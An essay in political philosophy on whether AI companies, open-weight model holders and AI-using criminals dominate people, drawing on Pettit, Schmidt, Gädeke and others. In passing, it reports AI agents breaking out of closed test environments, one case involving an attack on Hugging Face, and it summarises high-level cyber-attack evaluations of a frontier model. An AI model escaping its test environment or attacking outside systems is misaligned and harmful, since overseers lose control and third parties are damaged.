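Many people use an AI model through another business's product. The model's developer sets that business's terms and may change them. With Fable 5, for example, Anthropic began to keep all customers' data for 30 days, including data from those who used the model through another company's platform. It said it needed the data to detect attacks, promised not to train models on it, and logged any staff access. These precautions are sensible, but a clinic that had promised its patients that no such records would be kept would have had to break that promise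 or go without the model.

AI companies also decide the price and availability of their models. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for the first two weeks, and announced that subscribers would then have to pay extra for it until the company had enough computing capacity. It also promised to give notice of any changes. Notice gives a business time to look for alternatives, but the company still makes the decision.

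Terms of use can also affect elections. Hamilton describes how Victor Miller used OpenAI's ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would stand for mayor. OpenAI blocked his access, which ended the bid. Even if a chatbot shouldn't run a city, a company removed a would-be candidate from an election under its own rules, though one would expect election law to decide who may stand.

Some customers are more exposed to domination than others. Anthropic sells its models partly through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have their own models and can negotiate. A start-up with one product and one supplier has to take the standard contract. The same terms may therefore let an AI company dominate the start-up but have little effect on Microsoft.

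The people subject to an AI system's decisions have the least control over it. If a bank uses an AI system to assess loans, the bank can complain to the developer or change suppliers. The applicant has no contract with the developer and may not know which model the bank uses. Hamilton borrows a remedy from Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram. They argue that automated decisions could even reduce domination by removing the influence of officials' moods and prejudices, provided that citizens can contest the results and the public's representatives oversee the system. Like Maas's proposals, this remedy gives control to the people the system affects, including those who never chose to use it.

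### Can a company restrain itself?

Developers often reply that they limit their own power. Republican theorists welcome self-restraint, but deny that it makes anyone less dominated. A sincere promise makes a company less likely to misuse its power, just as kindness makes a slaveholder less likely to, but the company remains free to break or rewrite the promise.

OpenAI made an unusually strong promise of this kind on November 30, 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that all the leading companies would agree on a series of thresholds, and none would pass one without showing that it had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.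 Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future.

This proposal asks for more than good character, because a rival that could detect and punish a breach of agreed limits would be an external check. But the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that didn't. As published, the proposal would give members of the public no way to stop a company from exceeding a limit or to hold it accountable afterward.

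The companies might fill in those details themselves by writing clear rules and hiring independent auditors to enforce them. By Lovett's procedural standard, this would reduce domination, since no company could act on a whim. By Pettit's standard, the companies would resemble the ruling group that writes down its own privileges. They would control one another, but everyone else would still live under rules that the companies had written and could agree to change.

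OpenAI's leaders seem to accept part of this objection. The November post says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had already written in *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023) that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems need strong public oversight, and that they did not yet know how to design it. More recently, OpenAI has said it will start building voluntary standards with other companies "with or without government support". These might be a useful start, but a company can stop following them whenever it chooses.

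It may also have strong reasons to leave. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost". The pause is evidence that a company will sometimes restrain itself even when this is expensive. But the public shouldn't have to rely on such restraint, because the expense might lead a company in financial trouble or under new management to decide differently.

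### Competition, law and safety

In the November post, OpenAI says that competition between companies "gives people choice" and helps to prevent a concentration of power. Republicans can take this seriously, since Pettit has argued that in a well-functioning labor market, workers who can easily find another job are not at the mercy of any one employer. Similarly, a developer that expects to lose customers if it treats them badly has a reason to treat them well even if it lacks goodwill.

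This protection is weakest for the newest models. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months. If so, a customer who needed those abilities and fell out with Anthropic might have had to wait that long for a substitute. Customers who needed AI for ordinary writing and programming could realistically leave, because several companies offered good alternatives.

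Hamilton gives two further reasons not to rely on exit. Some services are so widespread that avoiding them would mean practically giving up the internet, and many jobs with it. A person who quits social media also still lives under politicians its users help elect. The loan applicant is in a similar position, since the bank makes the choice.

Defenders of the companies can also point out that contracts and consumer protection law already limit what a company may do to its customers. Hamilton credits the European Union's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act with making large platforms more accountable, but still thinks multinational companies move too fast for national governments and largely regulate themselves.

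The order of June 12 suggests that a company's home government, at least, can restrain it, since that government took a leading model away from everyone in one evening. But the order gave customers no control over their access, and many of them could not vote for the government that issued it. In its statement that day, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but asked for a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

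The companies' best reply is that restricting access protects people. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because a model that finds software flaws for owners to repair can also find them for criminals to exploit. It estimated that for most of the partners it chose, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Those people also have a stake in who gets the model. If Anthropic had released it to everyone in April, it would still have been making the decision alone, and strangers might have been harmed as a result.

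This is a good argument for having a gate, and Konwinski's criticism doesn't fully answer it. Someone had to decide about Mythos Preview, and it isn't obvious who else was ready to. Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which public money, philanthropy and companies would give independent scientists the computing power and models to work on the most advanced AI. They would then depend less on a few companies, but someone would still have to decide which scientists could use a tool for breaking into power grids.

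The safety argument doesn't show, however, that the company alone should decide who gets access. The standards that Anthropic asked of the government would also suit its own program. Anthropic could publish its admission criteria, give reasons for refusals and let an independent body hear appeals, all without giving criminals access to the model. Who does the vetting still matters after the public release of Fable 5, because access to the later Claude Mythos 5.1 "remains limited to a small set of vetted organizations", according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

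### Choosing among masters

Even if competition worked perfectly and anyone could switch developers in an afternoon, American labor republicans of the nineteenth century would still have objected to people's dependence on those developers. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch, who recovered their ideas in *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth* (2015), gives most attention to the Knights of Labor, a large workers' organization of the 1880s. The Knights knew that a worker could leave any particular employer, but they argued that being able to choose a master didn't make the worker independent. Like the freed slave in Proudhon's argument, a worker without property had to depend on some owner and could expect much the same orders from the next one.

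Gourevitch calls this structural domination. The way a society distributes property may be enough to leave one group needing what another owns, even if employers don't conspire.

The same argument applies to AI if developers all reserve the same powers. If each can change its terms, cut off a customer and forbid anyone to use its model to build a competitor, switching developers only changes which company has these powers over you. A programmer who can't compete without a leading model is then in a position similar to that of the nineteenth-century worker, who could leave one employer only by working for another.

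But the comparison is limited, because the worker had to find an employer or go hungry, while most people can still refuse to use a chatbot without losing much. The charge of structural domination by AI companies is therefore serious for people who can't earn a living or protect their systems without the strongest models, but weak for someone who uses one to plan a holiday. It will apply to more people if employers come to expect everyone to work with these models.

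The Knights' remedy was for workers to own their workshops together, so that they would need no master. An AI user could gain similar independence by owning a share in a jointly owned model, or by keeping a copy of an open-weight model that no company could take back.

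## Does giving everyone powerful AI end domination or make it mutual?

People who keep a copy of an open-weight model on their own machines don't depend on the company that made it, or on a government that could order the company to cut them off. In the summer of 2026, this independence became a central argument in a dispute over whether the United States should restrict open-weight models.

The dispute followed the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 rattled Silicon Valley by performing almost as well as the leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On July 24, a group of companies published an open letter defending open weights. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, a little later, OpenAI.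 Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026), although Google and OpenAI also depend on selling access to closed models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

### The case for open weights

The letter argues that closing a model does not by itself make it safe, since closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The hidden limits on Fable 5 show why this matters for freedom as well as safety. An engineer who runs her own copy of a model knows it is the same model she tested last week, and nobody can weaken its answers without her knowing.

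Konwinski compares AI with railroads, electricity and the internet. Other businesses came to depend on each of these, so whoever controlled it had a say in who could take part in the economy and who would profit. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize" and suspects Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that only Anthropic could easily meet.

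Open weights can also protect people from governments. Kahn mentions that British officials were assessing how losing access to the best American models would affect the country's businesses. One reason was the American order in June that cut foreigners off from Fable 5. That order would not have affected a British hospital running an open-weight model on its own servers.

Some advocates add that other AI risks are greater than those from open-weight models. The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, considers open-weight models the mildest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier developer, when staff are testing a new model or someone with access makes a mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. This supports antirez's worry about the newest models, but it is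 weak evidence about what people might later do with models that anyone can download.

All these arguments concern the relation between a user and a supplier. But everyone else can have a copy of the weights too, and some of them may want to use it against you.

### The Wild West

In *Domination without Inequality?* (2018), the philosopher Andreas Schmidt describes a Wild West where everyone is an excellent shot. Whoever shoots first will almost certainly kill the other person. Nobody avenges the dead, and no law punishes the killer. Schmidt argues that people in this setting dominate one another even though they have equal power.

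That conclusion is hard to avoid on Pettit's definition. Anyone you meet can kill you, and you don't control whether they do. Your own gun gives you preventive control only if you shoot first, before you know whether the other person means any harm. You have no abortive control, because the first shot kills, and no responsive control, because you would be dead and nobody else would act. You are alive only because each of your neighbors chooses to let you live, and republicans objected to the position of a slave with a kindly master for the same reason.

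Equally powerful people can deter attacks if they are able to hit back. In the Wild West example, nobody can hit back because the first shot is fatal. Schmidt also discusses mutually assured destruction, in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after being attacked.

This kind of deterrence provides some responsive control, because the prospect of devastating retaliation restrains a government much as the prospect of a tribunal restrains an employer. So the two powers probably dominate each other less than the gunmen do.

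Deterrence is a poor substitute for an employment tribunal. By the time you retaliate, you have lost whatever you hoped to protect, so your enemy may doubt that you would do it. Your threat also won't stop someone who has misread a radar screen or doesn't mind dying. And a tribunal applies rules that worker and employer can both help to shape as citizens, whereas each nuclear power decides alone whether to fire, so your survival still depends on someone else's judgment.

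Deterrence also becomes less reliable as more people acquire the weapon. Suppose each holder independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking in a given year, whatever the consequences. With two holders, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 0.02 percent. With 10,000 holders, it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63 percent. These figures measure the risk of harm, not the degree of domination.

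### Three ways to arrange gun ownership

Schmidt uses the argument to compare three gun regimes. Under prohibition, no private person has a gun. Under unequal ownership, only some people have one. Under equal ownership, everyone has one.

In a village of ten people where three have guns, each armed villager could shoot any of the other nine at will, which makes 27 cases of one person having that power over another. If all ten have guns, there are 90 cases, and if nobody does, there are none. Arming everyone means that nobody has to live unarmed among armed neighbors, but it also gives each villager more people to fear.

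The count is crude because it ignores any protection a gun gives. It also leaves out the police, who would still have guns under prohibition and whom citizens would have to control.

Schmidt concludes that republicans should sometimes remove a power altogether instead of trying to equalize it. This significantly qualifies their frequent recommendation to strengthen the weaker party. Pettit, for example, favors laws that let people protect themselves by filing for divorce or organizing a strike. These remedies mainly help someone leave or withhold cooperation. A wife who can divorce a domineering husband escapes his power without gaining a similar power over him.

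Whether spreading a power helps depends on how far people can use it to protect themselves without threatening others. If everyone in a village gets a strong lock, everyone is safer. Giving everyone a gun may deter some attacks, but it also gives each villager a new way to kill the others.

### When the law protects only some people

Schmidt makes exceptions for oppressed groups and for societies whose institutions are failing. Prohibition makes people freer only if the authorities enforce it evenly and protect those who have given up their weapons. Black Americans in the segregated South could not count on the authorities to do either.

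In 1957, Black residents of Monroe, North Carolina, asked to use the public swimming pool one or two days a week, because children had drowned in the local swimming holes. The Ku Klux Klan responded by driving convoys through Black neighborhoods. Robert F. Williams was president of the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. After someone threatened the branch's vice president, Albert Perry, Williams organized an armed watch at Perry's house. That October, a convoy escorted by the chief of police approached the house. The watch fired on it, and the Klansmen fled. The city council then banned the convoys.

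If Monroe had disarmed all its private citizens, Perry would have had to rely on a police chief who rode with the Klan. Guns gave Perry's defenders some preventive control that the law did not. Guns may also help a defender more than an attacker in cases like this one. Attackers can choose the time and arrive in large numbers, so they hardly need guns against an unarmed family. But one armed person behind cover can make the attack too dangerous for people who want to survive it. For example, George Dinning drove off a lynch mob of 25 by killing one of its members.

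Arms also protected people trying to change the law peacefully. In 1966, an armed group called the Deacons for Defense and Justice guarded the route of a voter registration march after a sniper wounded its organizer. Defense against private violence thus helped Black citizens gain a share of control over the state.

It is harder to argue that an armed population keeps a government in check by threatening to overthrow it. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan calculated that between 1900 and 2006, nonviolent campaigns to change a regime succeeded well over twice as often as violent ones. A small armed group may also mistake a legitimate government for a tyranny and impose its will on a majority that disagrees.

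Even the stronger argument about self-defense does not show that the law should let everyone buy a gun. Perry's friends had excellent reasons to arm themselves in a place where guns were available, but a law that makes guns easy to get does so for the Klan too. Similarly, a persecuted group may have good reason to keep its own copy of a powerful AI model. The group could, for example, translate and organize without relying on a company that answers to the government persecuting it, but its persecutors can download the same model.

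### Is AI more like a gun or a lock?

The same AI ability can sometimes be used both to attack people and to protect them. Suppose a water company and a criminal gang obtain the same model on the same day, and it is very good at finding software flaws. The company can use it to find and repair the flaws in its own systems. The gang then can't use its copy to exploit those flaws, a kind of prevention that a gun in the Wild West didn't give its owner.

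But the company needs staff, money and time to make the repairs before the gang strikes. A small clinic with old software and no technical staff may have none of these, so the same model could leave the water company safer and the clinic more exposed. Other dangers may be harder to defend against. If a model helped someone make a new disease, having the same model would not by itself give everyone else a vaccine.

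AI also has far more peaceful uses than a gun. Most people would live much as before if they lost the right to own a gun, but those who lost the right to run their own AI models could lose a tool for their work and would have to rely again on the companies they had hoped to escape.

Schmidt's prohibition takes guns away from every private person, but a ban on open-weight models would leave equally strong or stronger models in the hands of frontier developers, which are also private. Such a ban would therefore resemble unequal gun ownership much more than prohibition. Anyone who cites Schmidt to support it has to explain what would restrain the companies that kept their models.

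Guns are also much easier to take back than a model. In 1996, Australia banned many types of gun and bought back hundreds of thousands of them. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* quotes Amodei's point that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He adds that such models are very difficult to safeguard and that it is very difficult to monitor how people use them. A government that regrets allowing a release can punish people who misuse the model, but it can't count on finding every copy.

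A developer can publish a model's weights later but can't unpublish them, which is a reason for caution with any model that might be very dangerous. But waiting is also risky, because the people who decide when to publish may be the ones who profit from keeping the weights secret, and they may become harder to overrule the longer they hold them. Rules that depend on what a particular model can do might avoid an all-or-nothing choice.

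### Who can run the models?

Even if every developer published its weights, people would not have equal power, because they would also need computers to run the models. Gupta, who writes a technology blog, notes that Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes and needs 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. Almost every team using it will therefore have to pay someone else to run it, and most will probably pay Moonshot, its developer. Moonshot's daily revenue has reportedly grown at least sixfold since it gave the weights away.

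Amodei made a broader version of this point in August 2026, in an argument on the social media platform X. The investor Gavin Baker had accused him of wanting only Anthropic and the US government to decide who gets the most powerful AI. Baker had also heard from several people that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called that story "complete and utter nonsense".

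In his post, Amodei denied that the choice was between distributing AI widely and giving it to a few chosen companies and politicians. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because the strongest models take so much computing power to train and run. In his view, open weights help somewhat but "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", who he said were roughly the frontier developers and perhaps the hardware makers.

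Suppose a city government and a large company download the same model. The city can afford to run a few copies, while the company runs 10,000 and sets each to work on a different part of a problem. In a legal dispute, the company can search far more documents than the city and prepare more arguments than the city can answer. They have equal access to the weights, but the company still has much more power. Giving everyone the weights is therefore closer to unequal gun ownership than to a Wild West where everyone is equally armed.

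The imbalance may grow. In the podcast interview *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and the chip industry analyst Dylan Patel discuss how Anthropic and OpenAI are on course to control most of the world's usable computing power by 2028. The two companies can earn more from each chip than their competitors can, so they can outbid everyone else. This forecast could fail if chips became plentiful or investors lost patience, but the two speakers could not agree on anything that would counteract the pressure toward centralization.

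Defenders of open weights have a good partial answer. A company that keeps its model secret is the only one that decides who may offer it to customers. If the company publishes the weights, any firm with enough chips can offer the model, and a customer who has a dispute with one host can move to another without rebuilding everything around a different system. Smaller open-weight models can also run on an ordinary computer. They are weaker, but a lawyer who wants help with confidential documents may care more about privacy than about having the best model.

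Amodei's claim that the concentration has nothing to do with regulation is also too simple, because Anthropic wants governments to influence who gets computing power. It supports tighter restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which would leave some holders of open weights less able to use them. It has a serious reason, which is that authoritarian governments might use powerful AI to gain lasting military superiority or to repress their own people.

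Sacks replied to Amodei mainly on regulation. He warned that a "DMV for AI" would make companies wait in long lines for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. His reply does not answer the point about hardware, because power can concentrate in the owners of chips even without a regulator. Amodei says that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. For example, California's SB 53 exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also compares fair institutions to courts, which can be stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. A republican would agree, provided that the people living under the institution control it.

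The protection open weights give also depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Kimi K3's performance suggests that the gap is months, not years. A hospital that uses AI to summarize patient records would hardly notice that gap, but it matters much more in a contest. If one side's model can find software flaws that the other side's can't, a few months may be enough to break into thousands of systems or to repair them.

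Comparisons between published models can also understate the gap, because the strongest models may not be publicly available. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organizations it chose, and a government could restrict its own model in the same way. Anthropic has warned that the most dangerous model may be one a Chinese developer trains in secret and gives only to the army. Open-weight models would give citizens some means of resisting a government with a secret model, but they wouldn't make the two sides equal.

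### Is the wrong dependence or inferiority?

Some philosophers deny that equals can dominate each other. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, argues that nobody dominates anybody in Schmidt's Wild West, because nobody has more power than anyone else. There may be plenty of arbitrary power there, but MacRae thinks domination also requires an imbalance.

MacRae argues that accepting Schmidt's view would force philosophers to give up much of what they usually say about domination, but does not claim that the view is incoherent. Philosophers say that domination denies people equal status, makes one person another's master and pushes the weaker party to flatter the stronger. None of this seems to fit a world of equally armed gunmen. The theory of domination would also become less useful for explaining what is wrong with a kindly slaveholder, a decent husband in a patriarchal society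 or a benevolent despot, since these cases seem to be alike in that one person ranks below another. Finally, MacRae thinks it would be harder to maintain that domination is always objectionable unless a stronger consideration outweighs the objection, because a moral complaint can seem strange in some cases of equal arbitrary power.

The first of these objections is weaker than it looks. To pass Pettit's eyeball test, people must have no good reason to fear others or defer to them. A gunman in the Wild West may have no reason to defer to his neighbors, but he has good reason to fear them, so he fails the test. He also has reason to avoid offending anyone, which is at least related to flattery. The objection about the kindly master is stronger. The master has a power over the slave that the slave doesn't have over him, and an account that treats the slave exactly like a gunman among equals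 leaves out that difference.

Niko Kolodny goes further in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He argues that the main wrong in slavery and caste is subordination, or having to live as another person's inferior, rather than exposure to someone else's will. One person can be another's inferior by being under their power, by having less power over third parties, or by getting less respect for no good reason. These inequalities are less objectionable when they are brief, limited in scope or easy to escape.

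Kolodny accepts that being subject to an equal's power may also be objectionable, but he does not count it as subordination. On his view, people who all held equally dangerous AI would have reason to worry about their safety, and perhaps about being subject to one another's will, but none would be inferior to another.

In a 2026 reply to Kolodny, Pettit thinks that a slave's main complaint is being vulnerable to the master's power, and that the slave's low rank follows from this vulnerability. He allows that domination and subordination may be separate evils. Slavery and caste are wrong in so many ways that both sides can use them as examples.

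Pettit's best argument is about what would end subordination. As he reads Kolodny, a powerful person subordinates a weaker one only if the powerful person uses or welcomes the power, or if the weaker one submits to it. His example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. On that view, Nora's subordination would end if Torvald were entirely well disposed to her and even regretted the power that the law gave him over her. Republicans want to change the law itself, because as long as it stands Torvald could change his mind.

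On Kolodny's account, if the executives of a frontier AI developer sincerely wished they had less power and their customers refused to be intimidated, there might be no subordination left to complain about, even though the company could still cut off any customer. Kolodny also holds that a person can't be the inferior of a collective body, so the complaint would have to be against the individuals who run the company. Pettit's account lets customers object to the company's power itself, whoever runs it.

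This is a good reason not to replace domination with inferiority. But Nora and Torvald have unequal power, so their case can't show whether equals dominate one another. MacRae could agree with Pettit that Torvald dominates Nora however kind he is, and still deny that there is any domination in the Wild West.

For AI, the disagreement affects fewer cases than one might expect, because holders of the same model rarely have equal power. An employer who uses an open-weight model to monitor staff has power over people who can't monitor the employer in return. On either view, the employer dominates them if nothing checks that power. The same goes for a company that can run thousands of copies of a model against a person who can run one.

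The two views disagree about a case in which two neighbors have the same model, similar computers and an equal ability to ruin each other. If Schmidt is right, a law that takes this ability away from both of them makes both freer, as long as they share control of the law. If MacRae is right, neither dominated the other to begin with, so the law has to be justified as a safety measure, like a rule against keeping dynamite in an apartment.

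## Do criminals who use AI dominate the people they threaten?

People are more likely to fear a swindler, a hacker or a terrorist than a neighbor who is exactly as powerful as they are. People who want to restrict powerful AI often point to what such criminals could do with it. If these criminals dominate their potential victims, a restriction that stops them makes the victims freer. Otherwise, the criminals may still be dangerous, but the restriction needs a different justification.

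### The mugger in the park

Republicans disagree about whether even an ordinary mugger dominates his victim. Suppose a mugger points a gun at you and demands your valuables. Pettit says that the mugger dominates you, since you can now do only what he allows. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, argues that this answer leads to a dilemma.

If the power to interfere is enough for domination, the mugger dominated you before he raised the gun, and he also dominates everyone else he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. That seems far too broad. The philosopher Henry Richardson thought it implausible that a kidnapper dominates every potential victim, since that might include all of us.

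If the mugger dominates only the person at gunpoint, then domination is the same as interference, because she differs from the sunbather only in that the mugger has started to interfere with her. On that view, republicans would have no complaint against a kindly slaveholder who leaves his slaves alone.

Pettit narrows the first answer by requiring that the mugger have the gun with him and know he could use it on you. A mugger who hasn't yet seen you at the far end of the park doesn't dominate you. Fewer people then count as dominated, but the sunbather still does if the mugger has seen him.

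Gädeke solves this by reserving the word "domination" for power that laws or social customs sustain. A slaveholder may be weaker than his slave, but courts, police and neighbors will take his side, so he doesn't need to catch the slave alone. In a society that punishes robbery, a mugger physically threatens everyone in the park but doesn't dominate them, because he has only *opportunistic* power, which he loses when someone turns up who can and will stop him.

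The same mugger would dominate some people in a different society. Gädeke imagines one in which men who mug women usually go unchallenged. There the mugger dominates the women he has noticed but not the men, because he would face punishment for robbing men. Women he hasn't noticed suffer what Gädeke calls systemic domination, since the same customs leave them without the standing to object.

She draws the line here partly because no government can make every assault impossible. If a chance assault counted as domination, a state could at best make domination unlikely. Freedom as non-domination would then be hard to distinguish from freedom as probable non-interference, the view republicans set out to replace.

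She also wants a theory that covers racism and sexism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her point with a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. He is stronger for a few minutes, but the law still treats him as property, so it would be strange to call him the master.

Lovett and Pettit keep the broader usage and call the mugger's power "opportunistic domination". They accept that it is much more limited than a slaveholder's, because it exists only in that one situation. But they still think it makes the victim less free, so they need another way to avoid saying that criminals dominate everybody.

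### Threats that people can't ignore

*Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett, 2019) uses a simple model from game theory in which *v* is how strongly one person wants to frustrate another's choice, and *c* is the burden of doing so, including effort and punishment. The person will interfere if *v* is greater than *c*. For a slaveholder who only has to cross a hot lawn and speak to his foreman, *c* is very low, so a mild wish is enough. For someone who would go to prison for years for holding a roommate captive, *c* is very high, so only an extraordinarily strong wish would be enough.

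Republicans care about what people could do if their wishes changed, but Ingham and Lovett argue that we can ignore some possible values of *v*. A possible set of wishes is ignorable if nobody would behave differently once it became common knowledge that the person didn't have them. (Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) Nobody prepares for an ordinary roommate to turn into a jailer, so ruling this out wouldn't change anyone's behavior. But if it were common knowledge that a slaveholder would never use his power, the slave could stop flattering him. The possibility that he will use it is therefore not ignorable, however kind he is.

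By this test, bandits dominate travelers in a country without law. Effective law raises *c* so much that only hardened criminals would still attack, and travelers can normally ignore them. So a criminal may dominate people without the support of prejudice or custom if they have to arrange their lives around what he might do.

Jafarov and Huseynli (2022), in *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability*, object that this doesn't make freedom independent of probability, and that someone can dominate you even if the dangerous possibilities are ignorable. They have a point, since people usually ignore a danger because they think it's unlikely.

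The test also depends on what people believe. If nobody in a town has heard that AI can imitate voices, learning that a certain swindler will never use it that way would not change anyone's behavior. His power would count as ignorable because the town was unprepared for it. A better test is whether people who knew the facts could safely ignore him.

### The lone fraudster

Suppose a man uses AI to send 50,000 people a convincing fake message from their bank, and 40 of them lose money. Deception counts as interference on Pettit's definition, so he interferes with those 40. On Gädeke's view, whether he also dominates them depends on what happens when they complain. If the police pursue him as they would any thief, he has only opportunistic power over them and does not dominate them. Most of the other recipients can ignore him if they take ordinary care.

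Thousands of such fraudsters may still make people afraid to answer the phone. But learning that one of them was harmless would be no comfort, because the others would keep calling. They also don't work together, so they aren't the kind of team that can dominate people. Their victims have good reason to be afraid, but it is hard to say who dominates them.

Official figures suggest that AI is already used in a good deal of fraud. In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The scammers' tools included cloned voices, fake social media profiles and forged identity documents. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) puts all internet crime at more than a million complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. AI-related scams therefore made up about 2 percent of complaints and 4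 percent of losses.

The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This may have more to do with the type of fraud than with AI, because iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the losses came from investment scams. The FBI also said its count might be too low. People who never realize that a voice on the phone was synthetic won't mention AI when they complain.

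The international police organization INTERPOL (2026) linked AI to more than half of cybercrime in Africa, and Diarra (2026), in *AI Now Drives 55% of Cybercrime in Africa, INTERPOL Finds*, gives the share as 55 percent of reported cases, with losses doubling to $484 million. The gap between 2 percent and 55 percent is probably due largely to how the two agencies count. A case "linked to" AI could involve a gang that used it to correct spelling or one that could not have operated without it. We can't tell from either agency's figure how much of this crime would have happened without AI.

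Ingham and Lovett's model helps explain why AI could matter even if it gave fraudsters no new tricks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a scam takes $50 worth of work and carries a 1 in 100 chance of a $20,000 penalty, for an expected cost of $250. If AI cuts the work to $1 and the chance of a penalty to 1 in 1,000, the expected cost falls to $21. Some people who wouldn't have thought the scam worthwhile at $250 might attempt it at $21.

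The fall in the chance of a penalty matters most for domination. A fraudster whom the police could catch but haven't yet caught is like the mugger in a well-policed park. If the police have given up on cases like his, he no longer needs luck to escape punishment, and his victims have lost the responsive control that the law was supposed to give them. Gädeke would also ask whose complaints the police ignore. If they investigate frauds against banks but not against recent immigrants, the immigrants lack the equal standing that the law ought to give them.

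### The extortion group

Suppose a criminal group locks a hospital's records, demands a ransom, and returns every year for more. This resembles a mob boss collecting protection money from a shopkeeper, and philosophers disagree about whether the boss dominates the shopkeeper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think he doesn't, because domination requires a claim to authority that society accepts and he only makes threats. Gwilym David Blunt thinks the boss does, because he has enough guns and men to set the rules of his relationship with the shopkeeper. Lovett and Pettit also think gangs can dominate people, since gang members act together.

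The encyclopedia treats the mob boss like Gädeke's muggers, who threaten people without dominating them, but her article is less categorical. She says violence is likely to create pervasive domination where nobody effectively enforces the law, and one of her examples is a poor, racially segregated neighborhood with organized crime but no police. To understand who dominates whom there, she would ask why the police stay away.

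A gang that attacks hospitals from abroad can be in a similar position. If its own government shelters it, the gang can count on escaping punishment next year as well. A hospital has to set money aside and think about what might provoke another attack, and it would stop doing so if everyone knew the gang had retired. Such a gang dominates the hospital by Ingham and Lovett's test. Gädeke can agree, because a government's protection is the kind of backing she has in mind.

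AI could let more groups do this. The best-documented evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, which mostly measured how well models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

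It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 notable organizations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

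*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a more realistic test. The institute built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

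The network had no staff trying to stop the intruder, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but the institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. A bank with a security team may therefore be able to ignore a gang that a small clinic can't.

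These tests measure what a model can do when someone directs it to attack, and a gang would first have to obtain such a model. Epoch AI thinks if these abilities became widely available, organizations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Until now, many would-be extortionists have probably lacked the skill to break into a hospital. If AI supplies that skill, the hospital will depend more on its own defenses and on the chance that the police will catch its attackers.

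### The person who could kill thousands

Advocates of restricting AI most fear someone who could use it to cause a catastrophe, for example by making a dangerous disease. Almost everyone would try to stop him, and no law or custom supports him. On Gädeke's view, he is therefore a terrible threat to people but does not dominate them.

This seems right if he plans to strike without warning. He wants nothing from his victims, so they can't win his favor by deferring to him, and most will never know that he exists. On Pettit's broader definition he does dominate them, but saying that they live by his permission hardly explains what is wrong with his killing them.

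Once a criminal announces what he can do and starts making demands, a government that has to consider his wishes before every decision has something very like a master, and so do its citizens. Gädeke doubts that anyone could gain lasting power over others unless other people at least tacitly allowed it, so she would look for whoever failed to restrain him. That is a reasonable question to ask about any company that sold him the means. But her account is least convincing here, because it would be odd to tell people who must obey him that they aren't dominated until someone has identified the institution at fault.

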